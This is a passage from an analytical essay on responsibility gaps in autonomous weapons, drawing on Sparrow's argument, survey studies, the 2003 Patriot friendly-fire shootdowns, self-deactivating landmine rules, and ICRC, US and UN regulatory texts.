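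Simpson and Müller accept this possibility and illustrate it with a bridge. Engineers must build the bridge to a required degree of reliability, its "tolerance level", which reflects the cost of building it and the harm a failure would do. If a bridge with a five-ton limit collapses under a seven-ton truck, the driver is responsible, and if it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is. But if it collapses after rain that comes once in 300 years, perhaps no one is responsible, because the money needed to make it withstand such rain could have done more good elsewhere. A single case may not show whether a medicine met its standard. A company may be responsible, but not to blame, for the hallucinations its anti-malaria drug causes in a few patients.

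Simpson and Müller think that autonomous weapons can create the same gap in blame, but that armies may still use some of them if doing so distributes risk fairly. The comparison with a bridge is weaker here, because people who cross a bridge benefit from it, while soldiers who surrender gain nothing from the enemy's aircraft and have not agreed to the risk. If a government's standard allowed one massacre in a million flights, the government would have to tell the victims' families that the massacre was within tolerance. But an official would have chosen that figure, and the families could ask her to defend it.

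### Dogs, child soldiers and subordinates

We already hold people responsible for agents they do not fully control. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises proposals to treat those who use machines like people who supervise subordinates or train animals. A dog's owner can't predict whom it will bite, but she ought to know that dogs bite, and she can restrain it with a lead and a muzzle.

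The comparison supports liability better than it supports blame. If a gentle old dog bites a child for the first time, we may expect its owner to pay for the treatment without thinking she did anything wrong. But payment is an inadequate response to a war crime, and Vallor and Vierkant doubt that a corporate fine without blame would satisfy the victims of a grave harm.

Simpson and Müller use Sparrow's example of child soldiers to argue against him. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, and Simpson and Müller have no doubt that he and his adult lieutenants are responsible for the killings the children carried out. They contrast this with the murder of a British toddler by two ten-year-old boys in 1993. If the boys' parents could not have foreseen it, no one was fully responsible for that death. Kony, however, armed children and led them where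 unjust killings were probable. Simpson and Müller add that it is negligent to give anyone a task he is not yet competent to do, such as letting a learner driver drive alone.

This is a good answer to Sparrow when an army uses a weapon that is not yet competent, but it doesn't settle the case of an aircraft that has passed every reasonable test. We don't blame the examiner if a driver who passed his test last year runs someone over.

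The law of war's version of a supervisor's duty is the doctrine of command responsibility, under which a commander may be guilty of her forces' crimes if she knew or should have known about them and failed to act. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that having studied a weapon's documented capabilities does not show that a commander should have known what it would do, because the machine may act too fast to give her any warning before the harm occurs. It is easier to hold the state responsible, since the officers who authorised the attack are part of the state.

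Keeping a human between the software and the weapon doesn't remove the difficulty. According to *Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation*, commanders remain legally accountable for attacks on targets that software has proposed. When the software proposes targets faster than people can review them properly, commanders have little chance to exercise that responsibility.

### Sharing the responsibility

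Designers, testers, buyers and politicians also made decisions that led to the bombing. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* assigns responsibility to the people who design a system and delegate tasks to it, not to the system. *Establishing human responsibility and accountability at early stages of the lifecycle* looks for the human decisions at each stage of a defence system's life, beginning well before anyone uses it. One obstacle is that lawyers may not know how the technology works and engineers may not know the law of war.

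A record of these decisions could help an inquiry find the manager who, say, cut surrender scenarios from the tests to save time. But if everyone had done their job well, there would be no culprit to find. And if 200 people each contributed a little, it may be unfair to punish any one of them severely.

Blame may also fall on the wrong person. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on people who work with robot swarms, uses Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who is blamed for a whole organisation's failures because she was nearest to the machine. Blaming her protects the organisation, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside.

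*Crisis Governance at the Joints* also divides the responsibility gap into four. There may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain the decision, no public body that explains itself to citizens, or nobody with the awareness, ability and motivation to prevent the harm. People can close some of these gaps while others stay open. Even if nobody is to blame for the massacre, the air force can investigate it, tell the families what happened and ground the aircraft. This would meet part of Sparrow's demand, but not the part that the families learn the reasons for the killing, which may lie in the settings of a neural network that nobody can interpret.

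### Doubts about the gap

Daniel Tigard, whose argument Danaher summarises, denies that there is a responsibility gap. If a person is responsible for what the machine did, there is no gap. If neither the machine nor any person is a fitting target for blame, then it is a mistake to demand someone to blame, just as it would be if lightning killed a hiker.

*From liability gaps to liability overlaps* contrasts lightning with a drone that crashes into someone, because people knowingly chose to launch the drone. Their choice is a good reason to look for someone responsible, though Tigard can reply that the search may find no one who did wrong. He is right that a frustrated wish to blame someone does not prove an injustice. But Sparrow can accept this and still object to the aircraft, because he thinks armies should not kill people in ways for which nobody is responsible. Pointing out that nobody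 is responsible for such a killing is therefore no defence against his objection.

One might instead hold the aircraft accountable without holding it responsible. People would treat it as the source of a wrongful act and disable it, as they might put down a dangerous dog, without thinking it deserved to suffer. Dane Gogoshin, whose view Vallor and Vierkant discuss, goes further and argues that a machine is a responsible agent if it can reliably behave according to moral norms. Vallor and Vierkant object that holding people responsible is supposed to develop their own understanding of moral reasons. Engineers who adjust a machine's behaviour give it no such understanding.

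Disabling the aircraft is a sensible precaution because it may prevent another massacre, but it achieves little as a punishment. Other copies may run the same software, so destroying only the aircraft that dropped the bomb protects nobody from the rest, and destroying them all amounts to a product recall. It also doesn't help the families find out who allowed the aircraft to fly.

### Tragic choices

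Danaher thinks machines can create responsibility gaps and that some of these are welcome. He imagines a doctor with the resources to save only one of two patients, aged 80 and 50. Whatever she does, she fails someone she had a duty to save. People cope with such choices by persuading themselves that there was no real conflict, by passing the decision to someone else, or by making it and living with the guilt. Danaher argues that passing the decision to a machine can sometimes reduce the psychological and moral burden, provided we accept the resulting gap in responsibility.

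How much a machine relieves people of the choice depends on how it works. If a hospital's program assigns the last ventilator by a fixed rule, the managers who adopted the rule have already chosen between older and younger patients. They may feel less guilt than a doctor at the bedside would, but the patients' families can still ask them to defend the rule. Danaher's argument also does not help the owners of Sparrow's bomber, because the choice between killing prisoners and sparing them is not tragic when killing them is simply wrong.

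### Someone whom blame can affect

Vallor and Vierkant think the debate has paid too much attention to knowledge and control. They argue that people often lack both, since hunger, tiredness and unconscious prejudices may influence what we do, and we may invent explanations afterwards. They acknowledge that researchers dispute how reliable and important some of the psychological findings behind this claim are. Yet we continue to hold one another responsible, and Vallor and Vierkant think this is justified when it helps people become more responsive to moral reasons. This only works if the person is vulnerable to other people's anger and hurt. Machines don't have this vulnerability, and organisations often shield the people behind the machines from such reactions.

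Vallor and Vierkant illustrate this with a diagnostic error that leaves a patient permanently disabled. If a doctor makes the error, she may not know why she made it, but she has to face the patient, and his distress may make her check her judgement more often. Suppose instead that the patient uploaded his results to an autonomous system, and that a medical professional, who is part of a large team, only checks samples of its diagnoses. Nobody on the team has met him, and it is unclear which of them should answer to him. But if one doctor invented, built and deployed the system by herself, Vallor and Vierkant think she clearly must answer to him, even though she understands the error no better than the team did.

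The lone inventor also differs from the members of the team because she alone decided to release the system and she alone could have withdrawn it. The example therefore does not show that control is irrelevant, and another of Vallor and Vierkant's examples suggests that it still matters. Passengers stranded by an airline can direct their anger at the desk agent, and it will hurt her, but automated systems now make the decisions and she can do almost nothing. They agree that she is not a fair target. An air force could likewise name an officer who must face the families after any wrongful attack, but she would be another moral crumple zone unless she also had real power over the aircraft.

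### A survey in three countries

Danaher warned of a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for what a machine has done although nobody deserves punishment. They might then blame innocent people, or lose trust in courts that refuse to punish anyone. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, later tested how people in the United States, Japan and Germany judge a case closely based on Sparrow's.

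They recruited 398 people online and kept 307 after excluding those who failed an attention test, answered too quickly or were not native speakers of the survey's language. Of these, 103 were in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany. Participants read that a General Smith had sent an aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory and that the pilot had bombed a column of surrendering soldiers, killing them all. Each participant was randomly told that the pilot was either an experienced human called Woods or EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions". Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how wrong the bombing was and how causally and morally responsible the pilot and the general were.

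Kneer and Christen found no significant difference in how wrong people judged the bombing to be, whether the human pilot or EMEX2 carried it out. Participants held the pilot more morally responsible than EMEX2, by 0.62 standard deviations in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. The machine's average responsibility rating was still above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany, and did not differ significantly from the midpoint in Japan. This is evidence against Sparrow's expectation that people would resist the idea that a machine could be morally responsible.

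Participants, by contrast, held the general more responsible when he had sent the machine than when he had sent a human pilot, by 0.58 standard deviations in the United States, 0.70 in Japan and 0.73 in Germany. These results contradict Kneer and Christen's later claim that people partly excuse commanders who work with an autonomous system. Participants did think the general who sent EMEX2 less responsible than a human pilot who dropped the bomb himself. When Kneer and Christen averaged the ratings of pilot and general, they found no significant difference between the human and machine versions. This is consistent with responsibility moving from the pilot to the general instead of disappearing, but it does not prove that there was no difference.

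The survey had no question about punishment, so its findings on responsibility are only indirect evidence of a wish to punish. Judgments about responsibility and punishment can differ. Kneer and Christen themselves cite a 2022 study by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, which found that superiors escape punishment more easily when they delegate a task to a machine than to a person. The survey also used a single story in three rich, industrialised democracies, and the description of EMEX2 may have encouraged people to think of it as a person.

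Governments can use evidence about what the public wants to foresee that a court which acquits everyone may face anger, or that a manufacturer could escape criticism by encouraging people to blame its robot. But this evidence can't show who deserves blame. If Peter Strawson was right to base responsibility on attitudes such as resentment, the public's attitudes matter more than on other theories, but people can still resent someone because they have the facts wrong. Someone who blames EMEX2 because he thinks it felt malice is mistaken about the machine, even if everyone in all three countries agrees with him.

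### The commander who could abort

Now suppose that Sparrow's commander watches the aircraft's video feed and has a button that makes it break off an attack. She could have prevented the massacre by pressing the button, but whether she is to blame depends on why she didn't.

The operator may see the soldiers' raised hands and the aircraft turning towards them, have a full minute to stop the attack, and do nothing. It no longer matters that nobody could foresee at take-off what the aircraft would decide, because she now knows and can prevent the result. If she wanted the soldiers dead, she is arguably as guilty as a pilot who bombs them, but less so if she froze. If she missed the attack because she was reading her messages, her ignorance is no excuse, since it was her job to watch. But if her superiors told her to watch 40 aircraft at once, much of the fault is theirs.

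In another version of the case, she cannot stop the attack. Suppose the aircraft releases its bomb four seconds after turning towards the column. The picture takes one second to reach her and her command takes one second to return, so she has two seconds to recognise the surrender and press the button. Or suppose the enemy has jammed the radio link. Sparrow expected both problems, because battles were getting faster and the enemy would target communication links early. It would be unfair to blame her for an attack she could not stop.

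She may also have no reason to press the button, even if the link works perfectly and leaves her plenty of time. Matthias points out that people cannot supervise a machine that has better information than they do. If her screen shows only a symbol marked "hostile", a working button is no more use to her than a broken one. Sparrow raises a similar doubt about fighter pilots who rely on software to tell friend from enemy.

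If the commander couldn't have stopped the attack, someone may still be to blame for deploying the aircraft without a workable stop. Kneer and Christen give the example of a driver whose wheel comes off. The driver is blameless if she drove responsibly, had the car checked and could not have foreseen the fault. If she had known the wheel was loose, we would blame her for setting out, even though she could do nothing once it came off. Similarly, a commander who knew the enemy would probably jam the link, and who counted on the abort button anyway, is responsible for taking that risk. If the manufacturer had assured her that the link would survive jamming but never tested it, the manufacturer is more to blame than she is.

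Using a weapon that nobody can call back is sometimes acceptable. An artillery crew can't recall a shell, but it knows roughly where the shell will land. As Wiener argued, people who cannot intervene need to know more before they begin. A commander who can't reliably stop an aircraft after launching it therefore needs better evidence of how it will treat surrendering soldiers than a commander who can.

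Sparrow also considers requiring a human operator to approve every attack, which is a stronger safeguard than an abort button. He agrees that this would avoid his problem for a time. The advantage is clearest when the radio link fails, because an aircraft that needs approval will not drop its bomb, while one that only obeys a command to abort will carry on. But he expects armies to abandon the requirement, because aircraft that must wait for approval would lose to aircraft that don't. An officer might then keep an abort button that she seldom has time to use, and after a massacre her superiors could still point to it and say that she had been in control.

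## Patriot missile batteries in 2003: seconds in which to stop a launch

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US soldiers had a power similar to that of Sparrow's imaginary commander with an abort button. They operated Patriot, a ground-based system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires its own missiles at those it classifies as hostile. Patriot batteries shot down two aircraft from their own side, a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April. The launches killed all three people aboard, though someone on duty could have prevented each one.

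### Permission and veto

Patriot has two operating modes, as Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it. Operators can also abort a missile in flight.

Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. He writes that its engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more likely, so the Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. It reversed this policy in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage each step of an interception. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but nothing worse happened,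 and Hawley thinks this success made the Army complacent.

An operator who can veto a launch still needs a reason to do so. To find one in time, she needs information that does not come from the system she is checking, and enough training to know when to doubt that system. Otherwise she can only guess whether to let it fire.

### The Tornado

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait at 2.48 in the morning, after a mission over Iraq. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of an RAF board of inquiry. As the aircraft began its descent, its flight profile matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters. The crew of a Patriot battery saw a symbol indicating that such a missile was coming straight at them.

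The battery sent an electronic query known as IFF (identification friend or foe), which friendly aircraft answer automatically, but it received no answer. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed. The missile killed the aircraft's pilot and navigator, named in the Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* as Kevin Main and David Williams.

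The board concluded that if the crew had delayed, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The board described the crew as launching the missile themselves, so the launch apparently needed their approval, not just the absence of a veto. Human approval of the kind Sparrow considered makes it clear who decided to fire, but it didn't prevent the crew from shooting down the Tornado.

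The first condition for a useful stop is that someone notices the danger in time, and nobody did. The danger was a wrong symbol, and the Patriot crew had little else to go on. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked a wider picture of the airspace. They also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's encrypted query, Mode 4, was working, but the Tornado's IFF had a fault unknown to its aircrew, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The board found that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the attack. It also counted the missing Mode 1 codes as a contributory factor, though an IFF set without power might not have answered in that mode either.

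The crew's training made them less likely to wait. The Army had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they had practised against generic threats without learning to spot false alarms. The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world. The board thought they should have been narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. Someone with a minute to act can easily press a button but has little time to work out that a radar display is wrong.

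### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before the system fired. According to Hawley, they left the system in automatic mode but had batteries put their launchers on standby, so no missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to ready. This was an effective way to prevent a launch as long as the launchers stayed on standby.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was near Karbala in central Iraq, flying back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the official account from US Central Command, which ran the war. One Patriot battery mistook White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, another battery also detected a missile and decided it was heading for the battery and the unit it was defending. These reports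 made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered two missiles launched.

Hawley tells the end of the story differently. The tactical director at the command centre, he writes, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired by itself. The director either didn't know about the mode or forgot it under pressure. Hawley adds that the track came from radar interference and that no Iraqi missile was there. The Patriot missile searched for a target with its own seeker and found White's aircraft. In The Daily Universe's *Casualty of War*, White's family said that he had radioed that he was being tracked and had about four seconds to evade the missile.

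If Hawley is right, the director could keep the launchers on standby and had the authority to do so, and the equipment worked as designed. The stop failed because the director lifted it by accident. A working stop command is of limited use to someone who doesn't know which mode the machine is in.

The agreement between the batteries was also weaker evidence than it seemed. Suppose each battery falsely reports a missile once in 1,000 opportunities (an invented figure). If their errors are independent, they will err together once in a million. But if the same interference causes errors in both, they may err together nearly once in 1,000, and the second report adds almost no evidence. Operators can't tell from matching reports alone whether the batteries' errors are independent.

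### Trusting a system that is nearly always right

Crews trusted Patriot partly because it seldom made such mistakes. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Patriot therefore shot down one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 sorties. But Hawley counts eleven Patriot engagements in all, and two of them (18%) were against friendly aircraft.

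A crew deciding whether to believe a hostile symbol needs a figure closer to the 18%. Even that may be too low, because it leaves out any false alarms on which crews held fire. The nine real targets were also all ballistic missiles, so they are little evidence of how far to trust the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which the Tornado triggered.

The Defense Science Board described Patriot's operating protocol as largely automatic and said its operators were trained to trust the software. It thought this design would be needed against heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft, and it called for more operator involvement and control.

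More control would help only if operators could use it well. An Army general asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts anyone can do this reliably, and he expects people who supervise self-driving cars to have the same trouble. US policy required "positive human control" of such weapons, but he says nobody clearly defined the phrase, and in practice it could mean little more than having someone at the console. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

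### Experiments on checking a machine's advice

Recent experiments give some idea of how often people follow bad advice from a machine. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. All 702 were 25 or younger and had attended university.

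Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst. They could change their answer after seeing it. The advice was right or wrong at random. Some participants read that its source had been tested extensively, and others read that testing was still under way.

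In the easier rounds, the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. For trials in which the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they believed the source was well tested, but that belief made almost no difference to the public.

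Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and they conclude that people distrust good advice more often than they follow bad advice. The 45% figure is doubtful. They say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant, but the 516 trials they list for the cadets is about the number one would expect if they had counted all the easier trials with AI advice. If they did, a cadet who had already answered correctly and kept her answer would count as rejecting advice that agreed with her.

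The lower rate of following bad advice is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that military training caused it. In practice rounds the public got 52% right, barely better than chance, while the cadets got 77% and had more reason to trust their own judgment. The test was also easier than a Patriot crew's task in one important way, because participants could check the advice against a picture of the aircraft. They also had good reason to be wary of the AI, since it was wrong half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research finding that people over-rely on automation more often when it is consistently accurate, as Patriot seemed to be.

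*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports two experiments in which participants made simulated decisions about whether to use deadly force while a robot gave them random advice. The advice reduced their accuracy by about 20%. Participants were less willing to change their minds after identifying someone as a civilian ally than after identifying an enemy. This reluctance to kill offers some protection, but it would not have helped the Tornado, because the Patriot crew thought they were shooting at a missile with nobody aboard.

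Laboratory results may exaggerate over-reliance. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found signs of it in nine studies and none in four. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, and the evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks similar to their usual work. The Patriot crews had a great deal at stake, but the Army had trained them to trust the system.

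### The cost of holding fire

Holding fire can also kill people, so the fourth condition, that the stopped state is no worse than running, holds if the track is a friendly aircraft but may fail badly if it is a missile. Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened areas it was protecting, and the Defense Science Board reports that none of the attacking missiles caused damage or loss of life.

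Suppose that an incoming missile would kill 20 soldiers, that a misidentified aircraft carries a crew of two, and that Patriot never misses. If *p* is the probability that the track is a real missile, firing leads to 2(1 − *p*) deaths on average and holding fire leads to 20*p*. Firing therefore leads to fewer deaths whenever *p* is above 2/22, or about 9%. If nine in eleven tracks are real, as in the engagements of 2003, the crew should fire. Training crews to shoot early was therefore not foolish, even though it contributed to the loss of the Tornado.

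But this calculation leaves out the option of waiting. Another few seconds might have shown that the Tornado was friendly, while a real missile would have come closer and perhaps become impossible to intercept. How long a crew can safely wait depends on what the track is, which they don't know.

Patriot crews sometimes know enough to hold fire safely. A Central Command spokeswoman told Arms Control Today that crews let six Iraqi missiles go because of where the missiles were going to land (*Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*). Holding fire was acceptable in those cases because of that prediction.

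After White's death, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, forbade them to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. This reduced the danger to friendly aircraft, but Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a battery to ask permission, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so nobody learned what harm the order might have done.

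People who aren't supervising an automated battery face similar pressure. The day after the Tornado was lost, a US F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to his jet, damaging the radar but hurting no US troops, the Associated Press reported. If he had held fire and the radar had belonged to the enemy, he might have been shot down. In March 2026, according to unnamed sources cited in The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026), a Kuwaiti fighter pilot shot down three American F-15s soon after an Iranian drone had got through and killed six US troops. All six crew members survived. A recent failure to stop a real attack may make people quicker to fire at the next thing they see.

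The fifth condition, that the harm already done is tolerable, gives a Patriot crew little room for error. An insulin pump may give a few slightly wrong doses before a dangerous one. A Patriot missile does no harm until it hits an aircraft, and then it may kill everyone aboard, so the crew can't wait for a smaller harm to warn them.

### Who answered for the deaths

Nobody seems to have been punished for either loss. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), Central Command found that the crew who shot down the Tornado had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had not been negligent, and it charged and disciplined no one. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. In its published summary, the RAF board criticised the computer's criteria, the training, the rules of engagement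 and the planning of the airspace, but blamed no commander or manufacturer.

Hawley reports that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director in the F/A-18 case, because there had been enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The recommendation was apparently not followed, because Central Command announced in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted. White's father, who had been a combat pilot in Vietnam, told reporters that he did not hold the soldiers responsible, but he thought Patriot should have been made able to recognise a friendly aircraft.

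A reprimand might have made the director a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for decisions that others had made years earlier. But excusing the soldiers doesn't show that there was a responsibility gap. Hawley had warned of the dangers of automated air defence in a 1992 paper, and he says operational tests later produced incidents of the same kind. He has an interest in showing that he was right, but the Defense Science Board independently noted that Mode 4 had performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. The people who set Patriot's doctrine, training and equipment could therefore have foreseen such accidents and had the power to make them less likely. It may be hard to say how much each was to blame, because many people made these decisions over many years.

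None of them could have predicted that a Patriot would hit this Tornado on this night. Hawley says that specialists in his field are very good at predicting what kinds of errors people will make with automation, but very weak at predicting when or how often. Still, knowing that crews will sometimes trust a false track is enough reason to give them a second source of information.

The Army later added oversight of decisions to fire and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was not much longer and that similar errors still occurred in tests. The Navy has since had an accident with a different missile system. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser *Gettysburg* fired at friendly F/A-18s over the Red Sea, destroying one and narrowly missing another, though nobody was killed (Defense-Aerospace, *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super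 Hornets and Opened Fire*, 2025). The Navy's investigation found that a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment had contributed (Seck, *Five minutes of chaos*, 2025).

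## Landmines that deactivate themselves, and the rules for autonomous weapons

The Patriot crews of 2003 had at most about a minute to stop a launch. A soldier who lays a landmine usually can't stop it from exploding, since she may be in another country when someone steps on it. She also can't know who will step on it or when, so a mine is one of the least predictable weapons in use, even if it contains no computer. Yet governments have agreed to allow some mines on condition that they automatically stop working, and have set numerical requirements for how reliably they must do so.

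### Mines with a time limit

The figures are in a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* allows armies to drop anti-personnel mines from aircraft or fire them from artillery only if at least 90% of the mines destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that deactivates it when an essential component, such as a battery, runs out for good, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days.

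If an army scatters 10,000 mines that only just meet the rules, 1,000 may still be live after 30 days and ten after 120 days. The back-up must therefore disable 99% of the mines that fail to destroy themselves. This is easier to achieve because a battery runs down on its own. Most ways of stopping a machine depend on something working, such as a radio link or a brake, but this one only requires the mine to lose power.

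We can measure the effect of the time limit in "mine-days", where one mine-day is one live mine in the ground for one day. If nobody clears or sets off any mines, 10,000 ordinary ones add up to 36.5 million mine-days in ten years. The same number of self-deactivating mines adds up to at most 300,000 in the first 30 days and 90,000 in the next 90. Even if the last ten never stop working, they add only about 35,000 more. The total is roughly 425,000, or 1.2% of the figure for ordinary mines. But 70% of those mine-days fall in the first month, when a self-deactivating mine may be as deadly as any other.

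The army still has to predict how often the mechanism fails, even though it no longer needs to know who will walk across the field in five years' time. Setting off a mine to test it destroys it, so the army has to infer the failure rate of the whole stock from samples. The protocol also forbids laying mines where the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and judging this requires some idea of who lives nearby.

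Armies may lay anti-personnel mines by hand without any time limit if they enclose the minefield. They must mark its edge, monitor it and keep civilians out with a fence or other barrier, and they must clear the mines before they leave unless another state's forces take over these duties. However, the protocol excuses an army from these duties if an enemy attack drives it out and makes them impossible to carry out. The fence may therefore stop protecting civilians in the kind of war for which armies want mines. Self-deactivation doesn't depend on who holds the ground, because the mine's battery runs down either way.

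Some mines have an anti-handling device, which sets off the mine if someone tampers with it. The protocol also bans self-deactivating mines in which this device could outlast the main trigger, because a "deactivated" mine might then still kill the person sent to remove it. Even a fully deactivated mine may do some harm, since a farmer who can't tell whether it is safe will stay out of the field.

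The protocol makes each side in a conflict responsible for all the mines it has used, and requires clearance without delay after the fighting ends. This is a forward-looking responsibility to deal with the mines that remain, and it doesn't depend on whether anyone could have foreseen a particular mine's failure. It also doesn't settle whether anyone is to blame when a child steps on one of the last ten mines.

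### Why the Ottawa Convention bans them anyway

The Ottawa Convention, a separate treaty of 1997, bans all anti-personnel mines, including those that deactivate themselves. A mine triggered by a footstep explodes whether a soldier or a child steps on it. A battery that dies on day 120 narrows the range of things the mine might do, but the mine can still kill a child at any time before then. It therefore fails the fifth of the five conditions for a useful stop, because the harm done before it stops may be intolerable.

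Defenders of self-deactivating mines can reply that the law of war doesn't require that weapons never kill civilians. Artillery kills them too, and an army without mines may fire more shells. If mines slow an invasion and give civilians time to escape, they might save more people than they kill. Since 2025, Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have left the treaty so that they can use mines against an invasion by Russia, which never joined.

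This is a serious argument for having mines, but it supports mines with a time limit less strongly. A country that wants to deter an invasion for decades would have to replace its 120-day mines about three times a year. It would probably prefer to lay mines when an attack seemed close, or to keep long-lived ones behind a fence. The objection about the child is much weaker where a fence keeps civilians out, but governments must choose their mines before they know whether the fence will survive the war.

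A complete ban is also easier to enforce, because an inspector who finds any anti-personnel mine has found a violation. If some mines are legal, she has to find out whether this type has a time limit, how well its mechanism works and whether someone was guarding the minefield.

### What the Red Cross means by "unpredictable"

*Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a March 2026 position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), describes autonomous weapons in words that would also fit a mine. Once someone activates the weapon, it strikes when something in its surroundings matches a general target profile. The user can't determine beforehand who or what it will hit, or exactly when or where.

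Since 2021, the ICRC has also asked governments to rule out "unpredictable" autonomous weapons. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* gives their indiscriminate effects as the main reason. By "unpredictable", the ICRC must mean something narrower than that the user doesn't know which target comes next, because that is true of every autonomous weapon, and the ICRC wants some of them restricted rather than banned.

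Two hypothetical weapons show the difference. The first attacks warships within a 20-kilometre square of open sea for one hour. Its commander may not know which ship it will hit, but she can check beforehand which ships are in the area. The second spends a week in a city looking for people who seem to be armed. Its commander can't know how many people will match that description or how many of them will be police officers, shopkeepers or children with toys. Both commanders face epistemic uncertainty, but only the first has good grounds for thinking that whatever happens will be acceptable.

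At UN talks in Geneva in September 2026, the ICRC's delegate agreed with several governments that the law doesn't necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself, according to an automatic transcript of one of the meetings, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The delegate said that users must instead be able to anticipate, direct and limit the weapon's effects in a particular attack. This standard allows for a weapon that nobody can recall after launch, provided that its users know enough before they launch it.

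But the ICRC doesn't think predictability is enough, so it also wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that directly target people. A weapon that reliably shot everyone who entered a valley would be very predictable, but it would also shoot soldiers who were trying to surrender. This reasoning is close to that of the Ottawa Convention, although software can be designed to attempt distinctions that a mine's trigger can't make.

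### The American directive

The US Defense Department relies less on bans. The January 2023 version of its Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to be tested realistically and designed so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. It does not require a person to approve every attack. If a weapon cannot complete its attack within the time and area its commander intends, it must break off or request further instructions. The department's principles for artificial intelligence also require the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

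Testing and deactivation are supposed to complement each other. Tests reveal the common faults before anyone uses the weapon, and the operator can stop it if a rare one appears. But nobody has taught the operator to recognise the faults that tests missed. The directive lets the department decide how much human judgement is "appropriate", so the amount can differ between a missile defence system and a patrol drone. This discretion also risks the problem that Hawley found in the Patriot units, where "positive human control" could mean little more than a person at a console.

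### The United Nations draft

A group of government experts, open to the 128 countries in the CCW, spent 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 drafting the elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. Its draft of 18 December 2025, the *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), contains a rule about prediction and a rule about stopping a weapon.

The draft prohibits countries from using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires in the circumstances. It only recommends that countries ensure that someone can deactivate such weapons in good time "and/or" that the weapons can destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. The 1996 protocol defines the same three mechanisms for mines. Because of the "and/or", a weapon that switches itself off after an hour could meet this recommendation even if nobody could switch it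 off sooner.

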